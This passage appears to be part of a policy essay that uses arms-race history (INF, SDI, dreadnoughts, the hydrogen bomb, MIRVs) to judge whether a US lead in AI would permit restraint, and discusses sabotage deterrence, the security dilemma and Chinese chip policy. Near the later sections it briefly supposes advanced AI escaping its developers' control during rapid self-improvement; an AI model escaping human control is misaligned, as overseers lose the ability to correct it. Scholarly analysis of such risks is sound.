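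Soviet documents support Wesley's doubts. For *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (2017), Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, examined internal papers, including those of Vitaly Kataev, a Communist Party official who worked on arms control. Podvig found that Soviet leaders took SDI seriously at first and in 1985 approved large research programs on missile defense and space weapons. The defense industry used SDI to win support for projects it already wanted. Soviet experts concluded that they could counter an American shield with much cheaper measures, such as decoys. Podvig judged that SDI was not decisive in advancing arms control and seriously complicated the negotiations.

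The order of events fits this account. SDI probably helped bring the Soviets back to Geneva in 1985, but it blocked a deal at Reykjavik in 1986. The INF Treaty became possible when Gorbachev stopped insisting on limits to SDI. Alexander Yakovlev, one of his closest advisers, had urged him to separate the issues. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, newly released from internal exile, had argued publicly that SDI would never work well enough to justify holding up other agreements.

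Reagan had changed as well. In a speech on January 16, 1984, he emphasized the two countries' common interest in avoiding war and called for dialogue. At Geneva in November 1985, he and Gorbachev jointly declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The political scientist Beth Fischer argued in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) that this turn came before Gorbachev took power and did not depend on any change in Moscow. An approaching election gave Reagan another reason to sound less threatening, and he had disliked nuclear weapons for years. Reassurance alone did not produce a deal under Chernenko, but it helped Gorbachev argue that he could give up missiles without inviting an attack.

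The most convincing explanation combines these causes. NATO's missiles gave the United States something valuable to trade, economic trouble made Gorbachev want better relations, and his new ideas led him to accept terms that earlier Soviet leaders had refused. Reagan's reassurance lowered the risk of accepting them. Historians can't rerun the 1980s without one of these causes, so they can't say exactly how much each contributed.

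### Did strength make the United States hold back?

The United States gave up 846 missiles because it could not easily withdraw an earlier offer, not because it had become strong enough to do without them. Reagan had offered zero missiles in 1981, before NATO had deployed any, and the United States had defended that offer in public for six years when Gorbachev accepted it. West European governments had also justified the deployment to angry voters by promising to negotiate. Nixon and Kissinger, by then out of office, both warned in 1987 that removing the missiles could weaken the defense of Europe. Their argument might have won if the United States had left its terms open until it felt strong.

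*NSC 68* proposed building up for an unspecified time before seeking an unspecified settlement. In 1979, by contrast, NATO announced how many missiles it would deploy and when, and two years later Reagan stated his terms for canceling them. With a schedule and terms set, a deal could not keep being postponed in the same way.

The Soviet Union had more of the weapons the treaty banned than the United States did. It kept adding SS-20s while it was far ahead and gave them up only after NATO deployed missiles of its own. The case therefore shows how a country that is behind can get the one ahead to accept equal limits by building up, rather than how a country can use its lead to slow down.

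### The war scare of 1983

The build-up that improved the terms of the INF Treaty also made 1983 one of the most dangerous years of the Cold War. Soviet intelligence had been looking for signs of a surprise Western nuclear attack since 1981, under an operation called RYaN. In March 1983 Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and, two weeks later, announced SDI. On September 1 a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people. On September 26 a Soviet warning system falsely reported that the United States had launched several missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm.

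In November, as the first new missiles were about to arrive, NATO practiced the procedures for using nuclear weapons in a command exercise called Able Archer 83. Soviet forces took unusual precautions, including loading nuclear bombs onto some aircraft in East Germany. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel that reviews American intelligence, concluded in a secret 1990 report that the United States might inadvertently have put relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger.

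Historians disagree about how close the two sides came to war. Simon Miles argued in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that Soviet leaders did not believe an attack was imminent during Able Archer. American intelligence agencies reached a similar view in 1984, before the advisory board challenged it. Even if Miles is right, a Soviet commander with only minutes to judge a warning was less likely to catch a mistake. Anyone who counts the treaty as a success of negotiating from strength should also count this risk, which came four years before it.

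Reagan seems to have learned from the scare. He wrote in his diary on November 18, 1983, that the Soviets were so afraid of attack that the United States ought to tell them nobody intended one. If the scare contributed to his speech in January 1984, the build-up led to reassurance partly by showing him how dangerous it had become.

### Chips that nobody would trade

A bargaining chip works best if the other side believes the program will go ahead. To convince them, a government has to spend money on the program and persuade legislators that it is worth having, and those legislators may then oppose giving it up. Nixon faced this problem in March 1971, when he worried that Safeguard's supporters in Congress would turn against SALT if a treaty threatened their sites. Burr quotes his wish to bring "our SALT position in line with our budget requests". This was why the United States made the four-to-one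 offer that the Soviets found absurd.

Kissinger had a similar experience with cruise missiles. In 1973 he encouraged the Pentagon to develop long-range versions, partly as a bargaining chip for the next round of SALT. The armed services came to value the missiles and resisted strict limits on them, which became an obstacle in the talks. The United States eventually gave up the ground-launched version in the INF Treaty but kept those launched from aircraft and ships.

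SDI was the most expensive example. Some American officials wanted to trade it for deep cuts in Soviet missiles. The Heritage Foundation argued in *Why SDI Is No Bargaining Chip* (1985) that a possible defense against nuclear attack was too important to bargain away, and Reagan agreed. At Reykjavik he and Gorbachev discussed eliminating all ballistic missiles within ten years, but Gorbachev wanted SDI research confined to the laboratory for that period. Reagan refused, and the meeting ended without an agreement. The United States had spent roughly $30 billion on SDI by the time the Clinton administration ended the program in 1993, and had not deployed the shield or traded it for anything.

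## Have states that were ahead actually held back?

Restraint tied to a lead depends on the prediction that a state with a secure lead will slow down. Three well-documented arms races test that prediction. Britain cut its battleship building for three years while it was well ahead of Germany, then increased it again in a panic. The United States could twice have held back a new nuclear weapon from a position of strength, with the hydrogen bomb in 1949 and missiles with multiple warheads in 1969, but it proceeded both times.

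### Britain builds fewer battleships, 1906–1909

When the Liberals took office in December 1905, Britain was building HMS Dreadnought, a battleship so fast and heavily armed that it made all earlier ones obsolete. The outgoing government had recommended starting four large warships every year. Many Liberals wanted to spend less on arms and more on social programs, and the party won a huge majority in January 1906.

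In July 1906 Edmund Robertson, the Admiralty's spokesman in the House of Commons, announced that Britain would start three dreadnoughts that year instead of four, along with fewer destroyers and submarines. He put the savings at £2.5 million out of £9.3 million, according to the Hansard record, *Navy Estimates, 1906-7*. He justified the cut by Britain's lead, saying the navy's professional chiefs considered the fleet's strength "overwhelming". For the following year he added a form of matching condition. Britain would start two ships, and a third only if the coming peace conference at The Hague failed to agree on reducing armaments.

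Arthur Lee, an opposition member who had served at the Admiralty, replied that the lead was mostly in old ships. A parliamentary return listed 61 British first-class battleships built or under construction, against 58 for the next two navies combined. Lee considered 19 of the 61 obsolete or nearly so, and thought the Dreadnought had discredited the rest. He wanted other countries to commit themselves before Britain cut anything. Otherwise, he predicted, Britain would soon panic and bring on "an avalanche of extravagant expenditure".

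In *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910*, Sondhaus puts Britain's lead in dreadnoughts at one year, but the construction dates he lists suggest it was longer. Germany began its first dreadnoughts 20 months after Britain began HMS *Dreadnought*, and finished its first almost three years after Britain did.

Germany refused to discuss disarmament before the Hague conference met, as members of Parliament pointed out to the prime minister (Hansard, 1907). Britain went ahead with the third ship. In November 1907 Germany published a law that would raise its building rate from three large warships a year to four. A few weeks later the British Admiralty proposed starting only two. Admiral John Fisher, the head of the navy, thought he could not justify more while Britain was so far ahead. Britain was acting on the lead condition, because it was slowing down although Germany was speeding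 up.

| Dreadnoughts and battlecruisers, finished or under construction | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1907 | 9 | 4 |
| End of 1908 | 10 | 9 |
| Spring 1911 | 27 | 17 |

By the end of 1908 Britain's lead had almost disappeared, counting unfinished ships. Britain had ten ships, four of them finished, and Germany had nine, none of them finished. But a ship took two and a half to three years to build, so ministers had to think about 1912. British intelligence also reported, mostly wrongly, that Germany was secretly starting ships ahead of schedule. In March 1909 Prime Minister Herbert Asquith assumed that Germany would have 17 of these ships by the spring of 1912, and the opposition leader, Arthur Balfour, assumed 21. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German program, said it would not have 13 until late that year. According to Sondhaus's dates, Germany had completed nine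 by April 1912.

Conservatives campaigned under the slogan "we want eight, and we won't wait". Asquith first asked for four ships, with four more if German building made them necessary, and in July 1909 he got approval for all eight. Over the four budgets from 1906 to 1909, Britain ordered three, three, two and eight ships, a total of 16. Four a year would have produced the same number, so the Liberals had delayed some battleships without reducing the total.

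Tirpitz had been enlarging his fleet in stages since 1898, and he wanted 60 large ships under a law that the German parliament could not easily reverse. The British cuts neither prompted this expansion nor slowed it. Sondhaus argues that Tirpitz's main mistake was to believe a Liberal government would never outbuild him.

The restraint did Britain little lasting harm. It never fell behind in finished ships, and it recovered its lead within two years because its industry could arm eight dreadnoughts in a year. Britain ended the restraint because of a forecast, not because it had actually lost the lead. The Liberals had cut the program mainly to save money. They did not think battleships were dangerous to the country that built them, so they had no safety work to finish and little reason to keep holding back once the public became frightened.

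### The hydrogen bomb, 1949–1952

In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, four years after the United States. By then the United States had well over a hundred. Some American scientists and politicians wanted to respond with a crash program to build a hydrogen bomb, then known as the "Super". This bomb would use an atomic explosion to set off nuclear fusion, and could be up to 1,000 times more powerful than the bombs of 1945.

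The government's Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers about the crash program. They were led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. Eight of the nine met that October, and none of them supported the program, even though their report (General Advisory Committee, 1949) gave the Super a better than even chance of working within five years.

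Oppenheimer and five others wanted the United States to promise unconditionally not to build the hydrogen bomb, because they thought it might become a weapon of genocide. They argued that an American program would not deter the Soviet Union from building one, and that if the Soviets did, the American stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi proposed that the president renounce the weapon and invite other countries to make the same pledge. They believed the United States could probably detect a test by a country that broke its pledge, and could then rely on its atomic bombs. Their proposal combined the two conditions, since it asked other countries to match American restraint and relied on the American lead to make asking safe.

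The advisers were relying on having enough bombs, not on being a certain number of months ahead. A stockpile that can destroy an attacker can still do so after the attacker builds a bigger bomb. A country with better AI may not have any similar protection once a rival overtakes it.

They also wanted the United States to keep strengthening the arsenal that made it safe to give up this one weapon. They recommended producing more nuclear material, developing atomic weapons for the battlefield, and continuing research on "boosting", which uses a small amount of fusion to make an atomic bomb more efficient.

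Most of the commissioners agreed with the advisers, but the physicist Edward Teller, the commissioner Lewis Strauss and Senator Brien McMahon were among those who wanted the hydrogen bomb. Its supporters argued that the Soviet Union would get one sooner or later, and that without one, America would be a second-class power at best. President Truman sided with them on January 31, 1950.

The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb on November 1, 1952, and the Soviet Union first tested a weapon of the same design in November 1955. *Sakharov's H-bomb* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1990) therefore puts the American lead at three years. Many accounts put it at less than a year because they count a bomb the Soviet Union tested in August 1953. That bomb got some of its energy from fusion, but it was probably less powerful than the largest American atomic bomb.

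### What would waiting have risked?

Herbert York, a physicist who had worked on the hydrogen bomb and was the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, later tried to estimate what would have happened if Truman had taken the advice. He set out his argument in an article, *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, and a book, *The Advisors* (1976).

York assumed that the Soviet Union would have ignored American restraint. In his scenario, the United States would have kept improving its atomic bombs and started a crash program only after detecting the Soviet test of August 1953. The real program had taken 33 months from Truman's decision to the first test. York thought a later one would have taken about as long or a little less, since by 1953 scientists had better computers and some experience with fusion.

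| | What happened | York's "worst plausible" case | York's "most probable" case |
|---|---|---|---|
| First American hydrogen bomb | November 1952 | September 1955 to April 1956 | September 1955 to April 1956 |
| First Soviet hydrogen bomb | November 1955 | November 1955 | 1957 or 1958 |
| American lead | 3 years | Between 2 months ahead and 5 months behind | Roughly 1 to 3 years |

York thought that if the United States had held back, the Soviet Union would most probably have taken longer to develop its bomb because it would have had less to learn from. The American test of 1952 proved that a much better design existed, and its fallout might have contained clues to how the bomb worked. By pushing ahead, the United States may have helped its rival catch up, much as American AI companies now help rivals that distill their models.

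York did not think a few months would have mattered, even in the worst plausible case. It usually takes years to turn a successful test into a large stock of weapons, and the United States could produce them faster. He put the chance that waiting would have led to a ban at much less than even, but he thought a ban would have been valuable enough to justify a small risk.

One objection is that the Soviet Union did not need an American example. Goncharov's *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* traces Soviet interest in fusion bombs to a memo of September 1945. Spies helped, but Soviet scientists developed many of the important ideas themselves. Historians still debate how they found the final design so quickly, which is the subject of Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea*. Yuli Khariton, who led their weapons laboratory, later said they had learned nothing useful from the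 American fallout. If Khariton was right, York's worst plausible case was more likely than York thought. York's claim that waiting was safe could still be true, but the United States would probably have lost its lead by waiting.

York may also have been too optimistic about the American side. Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found the key idea in 1951 while scientists were preparing a fusion test that the government had added in response to the first Soviet atomic bomb. Without a crash program, that test might not have been planned, and the idea could have come years later. York's worst plausible case omits the possibility that an American program starts late and then stalls.

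Truman also could not know, as York later did, that the Soviet Union would need until 1955. The CIA had just been wrong about the Soviet atomic bomb by almost four years. A few days after Truman's decision, the public learned that Klaus Fuchs, who had worked at Los Alamos, was a Soviet spy. Andrei Sakharov, the leading designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. This is a strong objection to Fermi and Rabi's pledge but a weaker one to York's argument, because York already assumed that the Soviets would not hold back.

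York makes a good case that the United States could have waited without serious military risk, but he says less about the politics. Americans were shocked when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957. A president who had deliberately let the Soviet Union build the first hydrogen bomb would have been in far more trouble.

### Multiple warheads, 1968–1975

A missile with multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs) carries several warheads and sends each to a different target. The United States first flight-tested one in August 1968. The Soviet Union began testing its own in the summer of 1973, so the American lead was about five years.

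Gerard Smith, head of the US arms control agency, wanted to use that time to get a ban. In June 1969 he proposed that both countries "stop where we are", freezing the number of missile launchers and giving up both MIRVs and missile defenses. A ban would be easiest to check before either country had finished testing, because satellites and radar could detect test flights. Once a missile had passed its tests, nobody could tell from a distance how many warheads it carried. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) reports that the United States had made only seven test flights with its Minuteman missile by then, but planned 21 more within a year.

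Smith's agency also had a less idealistic argument. The United States was ahead in putting multiple warheads on a missile, but the technology would eventually help the Soviet Union more, because the largest Soviet missiles could carry more warheads than the American ones. The agency estimated that by 1978 the Soviet Union could put eight warheads on each of 400 missiles, giving it 3,200 to aim at about 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

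The military opposed a pause in testing. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, objected that it "implies trust, in this case of an unpredictable adversary". His *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff* also warned that the Soviets might test in ways the United States could not detect. Other officials argued that MIRVs would overwhelm Soviet missile defenses and give American negotiators something to trade, as Krepon recounts in *Why MIRV?*. The Soviet Union was also adding 200 to 300 missiles a year, while the United States was adding none.

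President Nixon wanted to stay ahead. He remembered the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as "no contest" because the United States had ten times as many weapons as the Soviet Union. He could not get that advantage back, so he hoped to replace it with better technology. Kissinger told him that a pause in testing would limit his options.

In April 1970 the Senate voted 72–6 for a nonbinding resolution by Edward Brooke, a Republican, urging an immediate suspension of new strategic weapons. That month the United States offered the Soviet Union a ban on MIRVs, but Kieninger argues that Kissinger designed the offer to be refused. The proposal would have banned testing and deployment but not production, so the United States, which was about to finish its tests, could have kept making the weapon while the Soviets could not test theirs. It also required inspections on Soviet territory, which Moscow was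 known to oppose. The Soviet counteroffer allowed testing but banned production and deployment, without inspections. Smith later wrote that a cynic might suspect the two governments of working together to avoid a ban.

Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009) quotes the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, who recalled Kissinger joking that it was smart of the Soviets to suggest banning something only the Americans had. Nobody knows whether Moscow would have accepted a serious offer, because Nixon would not let Smith make one. Soviet negotiators had not raised the subject in the first round of talks.

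SALT I, the 1972 agreement on offensive missiles, did not limit MIRVs. Kissinger assured senators that the United States would keep its lead in warheads for the five years of the agreement, even if the Soviets deployed MIRVs too. By March 1973 he was warning privately of "an unbelievable strategic problem" if nothing limited the Soviet program. In May he asked Brezhnev to stop testing MIRVs on land-based missiles, although the United States would keep the ones it had. Brezhnev refused. Kissinger admitted to a colleague that the American position was so cynical it embarrassed him.

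The Soviet Union began deploying missiles with multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs) in 1974. That November, the United States and the Soviet Union provisionally agreed that each could have 1,320 of these missiles, a limit too high to restrain either of them much. Over the decade after SALT I, they added about 12,000 warheads, according to Atomic Archive's *Easing The Tensions*.

In December 1974 Kissinger told reporters, "I wish I had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully". He said in 1979 that both countries would have been better off without MIRVs, and in 1983 he called for eliminating them. Arms Control Wonk questions whether he had really failed to think it through. In July 1970 he had sent Nixon a memo explaining that American missiles would become vulnerable once the Soviets had MIRVs too. If he did understand the implications, he decided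 that the lead was worth that risk.

Some of what he feared did not happen, and the "window of vulnerability" was largely exaggerated. But MIRVs did make striking first more tempting, since one missile could destroy several of the enemy's, each with several warheads of its own. The United States later limited its ten-warhead Peacekeeper to 50 missiles and retired the last of them in 2005, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Rise and Semi-Fall of MIRV*.

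### Why being ahead was not enough

In all three cases, the leader was far enough ahead to wait, but it also had an advantage to lose. A ban on MIRVs in 1969 would have denied Nixon the one advantage he thought he could still get, and he saw little reason to forgo it when the Soviets had nothing comparable to give up. By the time Kissinger wanted limits, the Soviets had their own program and would accept only equal limits.

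Followers are reluctant to stop while they are behind. In 1964 the Soviet Union rejected an American proposal for a freeze because it would have kept the Soviets behind. They became interested in talks as they approached parity. Goldstein and Salib expect China to object to a pacing deal for the same reason the Soviets rejected the freeze. If neither the leader nor the follower will stop while there is a gap between them, they may be able to agree only when they are nearly level. At that point, neither can safely slow down alone.

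Leaders have been more willing to limit how many weapons they build than to give up the next generation of weapons. Britain made its dreadnoughts bigger while it was ordering fewer of them. The United States stopped at 1,054 land-based intercontinental missiles in the late 1960s, when American officials thought the Soviet Union had about half as many. No agreement required this, so it is a real case of a leader slowing down. The Soviets kept building and had about 1,600 by 1972. But the United States was already developing MIRVs, which would let it add warheads without adding missiles. Smith warned Nixon that a limit on some weapons would only "divert the arms race into the permitted channels".

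This matters for AI because the most important restraint would be on the next generation of models. A government could limit the number of data centers, or companies could release fewer models, while still racing to build a more powerful system.

The cases also suggest that the length of a lead in months matters less than the ability to regain it. Britain could relax because it could build ships faster than Germany. York was not worried about a Soviet bomb arriving a few months early because American factories could produce more bombs. With MIRVs, the Soviet Union, which was behind, had bigger missiles, so the United States had less chance of regaining its lead. In AI, the large American advantage in computing power makes the United States more like Britain in 1906, as long as it keeps that advantage and China does not find a way to need less computing power.

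### A leader that waited and stayed ahead

Britain had followed a more successful policy of restraint fifty years earlier. It had the world's largest fleet of wooden warships, so it had the most to lose from any invention that made them obsolete. In 1858 Sir Baldwin Walker, who oversaw British warship design, advised the government not to introduce expensive new types of ship until another country forced it to. France was already building the Gloire, the first oceangoing ironclad, and launched it in November 1859. Britain launched the larger and faster Warrior 13 months later, and within a few years it had the stronger ironclad fleet.

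York thought the United States could have done much the same with the hydrogen bomb. This approach works if the leader can see what its rival is building, has time to respond, and can then build faster. Britain had all three advantages over France. A country might not have time to respond to a secret AI program, particularly if AI had begun to speed up its own development.

Walker wanted to protect the value of the ships Britain already had, not to make the world safer. The United States likewise gave up biological weapons in 1969 partly because it had little military use for them. Leaders seem to find restraint easiest when a new technology threatens their existing advantage or adds little to it. The United States' advantage depends on frontier AI, so neither condition applies.

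Four or five cases are too few to show how often leaders hold back. Historians study arms races more than races that never started, and a government's quiet decision not to build a weapon may leave few records, so restraint looks rarer than it is. The United States was the leader in both nuclear cases, and the same Cold War fears influenced both decisions.

In addition, most of the leaders in these cases feared their rival, not the weapon itself. A dreadnought was no danger to Britain while the British navy controlled it. A government that believes its own AI might escape its control has a reason to slow down that neither Asquith nor Nixon had. Oppenheimer's committee came closest to this position because it thought the Super would endanger humanity whoever built it. Truman still chose to build it, even though he had the committee's report and a large stockpile to fall back on.

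## Does seeking a lead make the rival race harder?

If China adopted the lead condition too, it would have to race for as long as the United States was ahead. Suppose each country slows down only when it is more than six months ahead. Then neither slows down while the gap is six months or less in either direction, a range twelve months wide. If the threshold were Amodei's eighteen months instead, the range would be three years wide, and every published estimate of the gap in 2026 would fall inside it.

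Suppose the United States is nine months ahead. It can stop for three months, but then it must race at full speed to keep the other six. China has raced the whole time, and would have to gain another twelve months on the United States before its own rule allowed it to slow down. Two countries that follow this rule reach lasting restraint only if the one behind gives up or fails, for example by running out of chips or money.

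Two countries that both follow the matching condition can also get stuck, each waiting for the other to slow down first. But once both have slowed down, neither country's rule gives it a reason to speed up, whatever the gap between them, and neither needs the other to lose. A false report of cheating can still restart the race.

### The security dilemma

A country may race in response to a rival's lead even if it has no such rule and only wants to be safe. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains that when a state protects itself, it often endangers others, unlike a homeowner who puts bars on the windows, which worries only burglars. Before the First World War, for example, a British navy large enough to protect British shipping could also seize German colonies and merchant ships. The British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, nevertheless argued that Germany had nothing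 to fear from the navy because no naval victory could bring Britain closer to Berlin.

Part of Jervis's argument supports the lead condition. A state that can survive being cheated has a "margin of time and error", so it can wait to see what its rival does and need not match every weapon. His example is the scientists who opposed the crash program for the hydrogen bomb. But he adds that if a state is safe because it is more powerful than others, they will fear that it can exploit them, and will arm. He thinks it best if a state can withstand a rival's cheating without being able to threaten anyone. A technological lead doesn't meet that standard, because it protects a country by making it stronger than its rival.

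The severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether preparations for one look different from preparations for the other. Jervis combines these two conditions into four possible worlds.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Preparations look alike** | States that only want safety arm like aggressors, and striking first pays | The dilemma exists, but both sides can often be safe enough |
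| **Preparations look different** | There is no dilemma, but aggression may succeed, though with some warning | Both sides can be safe |

Submarine-launched missiles show how a weapon can ease the dilemma. In the 1970s they could destroy cities in retaliation, but they probably could not destroy many military targets and were of little use against the other side's submarines. So each superpower could build more without weakening the other's ability to retaliate. Accurate land-based missiles with several warheads, by contrast, could serve either to retaliate or to strike first.

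In AI, preparations for defense and attack mostly look alike. A model that finds flaws in software can help engineers fix them or help hackers exploit them, and the same data center can train a medical model and a military one. AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*), so two governments may reach different conclusions about who is ahead. Patching software at home and stockpiling vaccines are closer to purely defensive. Export controls, by contrast, work only by making the rival weaker, so China has no reason to see them as harmless, even though they cannot be used to invade anyone.

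Whether attack has the advantage depends largely on nuclear weapons. Jervis treats secure nuclear forces as equivalent to a strong defense, because a country that can always retaliate can ignore most of what its rival builds. Superintelligence might remove that protection by finding submarines and mobile launchers or by stopping missiles in flight. The political scientist James Fearon, whose argument Rendall and colleagues describe, thinks countermeasures could defeat such efforts even if a superintelligence directed them. China can safely be behind if Fearon is right, but not if Aschenbrenner is right that a lead of one to three years would be decisive. American writers who call the lead decisive are therefore giving China a reason to race.

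Jervis also describes a British army memo of 1903 about a possible railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author considered what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia built one, and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. The memo did not mention the possibility that neither would. Many American arguments about AI consider the same three cases and also omit the possibility that neither side builds.

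### Sabotage before the lead becomes decisive

A country that fears it is losing the race can also try to stop the leader. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, predicted that states would sabotage any rival that tried to dominate the world through AI. They called this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. A state might begin by covertly interfering with a training run, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centers as a last resort.

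Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that rivals would have these incentives with or without a doctrine, and that governments can make the situation safer by discussing red lines, agreeing on steps of escalation and letting each other inspect data centers. Their main red line is a fleet of AI systems designing the next generation of AI with no human involvement. A state that expects sabotage if it crosses the line may decide not to try. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, note that mutual deterrence would then slow both countries instead of speeding them up as a race does. This would be a form of matching that depends on threats. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that deterrence would become dangerously unstable if AI projects became so hard to hack that only missile strikes could stop them.

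Sabotage of weapons programs has happened before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists Allied operations against the Nazi nuclear program, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyberattacks on North Korea's. But China or the United States could destroy far more of an attacker's cities in return than any of these targets could have.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND researcher Michael Mazarr argues that the threat to bomb data centers is neither credible nor safe. He says neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and neither would have a clear threshold for when to try. A country close to superintelligence might also speed up, hoping to finish before its rival attacked. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues had earlier argued that a state gains little by giving in to such a threat,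 because halting its program would leave it about as badly off as having the program destroyed.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that such threats would still slow a determined rival, because it would have to spend heavily to protect its data centers. They also argue that red lines need not be precise. The United States has never specified how destructive a cyberattack must be to provoke a nuclear response, and no one has tried to test that threshold.

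The harder problem is seeing what a rival is doing, which AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) discusses. Even METR, with extensive private data, could not be certain in the summer of 2026 whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold for automating AI research. A Chinese intelligence agency trying to answer the same question would have more at stake and less information.

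Mazarr also disagrees with Hendrycks and Khoja about whether a country should protect its data centers. Mazarr wants the United States to hide, disperse and harden its own so that nobody is tempted to attack them, and to promise not to attack China's. Hendrycks and Khoja want countries to avoid hardening that could look like a drastic escalation, because rivals can no longer stop a protected project. Jervis described the same problem with missile defense, which protects people at home but also makes it safer for their country to attack. If experts in one country can't agree whether hardening a data center is defensive, Beijing and Washington probably won't either.

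A rival could attack easier targets than the American mainland. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and The Cairo Review warns that Beijing might move against the island if it believed American companies were close to general AI. A country that is falling behind could also automate its nuclear launch decisions, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system. That would not slow the leader, but it would make an accidental war more likely.

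Rendall and colleagues still doubt that China or the United States would start a war over AI. Most leaders probably regard superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a leader attacking a nuclear power over what looks like harmless research. Rendall's group thinks this could change if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, by the RAND researchers Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, examines these pressures. The newsletter Import AI concludes from their work that leaders who understand how powerful AI might become are more likely to consider a preventive attack, but are also the only ones with a strong reason to agree to slow down.

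### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual reasons for racing imply that the race is a mistake. These reasons assume that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act rationally to survive. If these assumptions are true, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack to stop it.

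Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might avoid this:

- China might not understand what superintelligence means. But then China would not be racing, and the United States would have no race to win.
- The United States might keep its progress secret. But a project this large needs huge data centers, a great deal of power and many researchers, all of which China could watch.
- China might think it could win, and so have no reason to attack. But it would believe this only if the race were close, and the United States would then have no lead to spend on safety.

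The last point is the most serious for the lead condition because, on these assumptions, a lead long enough to allow a pause is also long enough to frighten the rival into attacking. Spying creates a similar problem. If China can steal American models, the lead will not last, and if it can't, China has more reason to use force.

Winning the race would also be dangerous. Katzke and Futerman think AI could overwhelm every other military only if it improved extremely fast, which is also when people are most likely to lose control of it. If they kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over the rest of their country that the country had over foreign armies, which could end the democracy the race was meant to protect.

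They conclude that the two countries are in a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In their example, each country gets 10 if neither builds superintelligence and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country that thinks its rival will hold back with probability p can expect 10p from holding back and 1 + p from racing. Holding back is better if

p > 1/9, or about 11 percent.

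Even weak inspections could provide that much confidence. But the result depends heavily on how bad it is to win alone. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, each country would need to be more than 50 percent sure that the other would not race. Katzke and Futerman give another example of how a rational government might race anyway. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it considers both outcomes equally disastrous, it will build. An agreement would change its decision only by reducing the chance that China builds one to below 10 percent.

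Katzke and Futerman's argument also applies only to people who believe in a decisive advantage. They accept that a country can seek a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence. Their argument doesn't apply to someone who wants export controls to keep the United States a year ahead but doubts that a year would let it disarm China. It does apply to Aschenbrenner, who wants a lead for safety and also believes that such a lead could destroy China's nuclear deterrent. Rendall and colleagues point out that he seems to assume China would not start a preventive war.

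### What has China done since 2022?

China wanted its own chips and a leading position in AI well before the United States restricted chip sales in October 2022. It set up a national chip fund in 2014 and in 2015 published its Made in China 2025 plan, which aimed for China to make most of the chips it used. In April 2016 President Xi Jinping called dependence on others for core technology the country's greatest hidden danger. A year later China set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, as CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) notes.

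Several measures rose sharply after the controls:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| State chip fund, by round | 139 billion yuan (2014), 204 billion (2019) | 344 billion yuan (2024) |
| Chipmaking equipment bought in China | $28 billion (2022) | $50 billion (2024) |
| Chips made in China | 359 billion (2021), 324 billion (2022) | 451 billion (2024) |

The controls explain only some of this. The fund's second round was 47 percent larger than its first. At the same growth rate, the third would have been about 300 billion yuan, so the extra 44 billion is a rough estimate of what changed after 2022. But two earlier rounds are too few to establish a trend, and American pressure may already have raised the second, which came a few months after the United States cut the Chinese company Huawei off from American technology in 2019.

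The jump in equipment purchases is easier to connect to the controls, because Chinese companies had good reason to buy machines before the rules tightened further. Total chip output is much weaker evidence of their effect, since most of these chips were older types for cars and appliances, and 2022 was a weak year. An American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, far fewer than Nvidia.

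The controls probably had their largest effect on Chinese buyers. Jensen Huang said in May 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent in four years. He wanted looser controls, but Nvidia's share clearly fell. Chinese AI companies had preferred Nvidia's chips, and once they could not rely on getting them, Huawei gained customers it would otherwise have struggled to win. The Cairo Review describes Huawei's effort to rebuild the whole chip supply chain inside China as evidence that the country is difficult to hold back.

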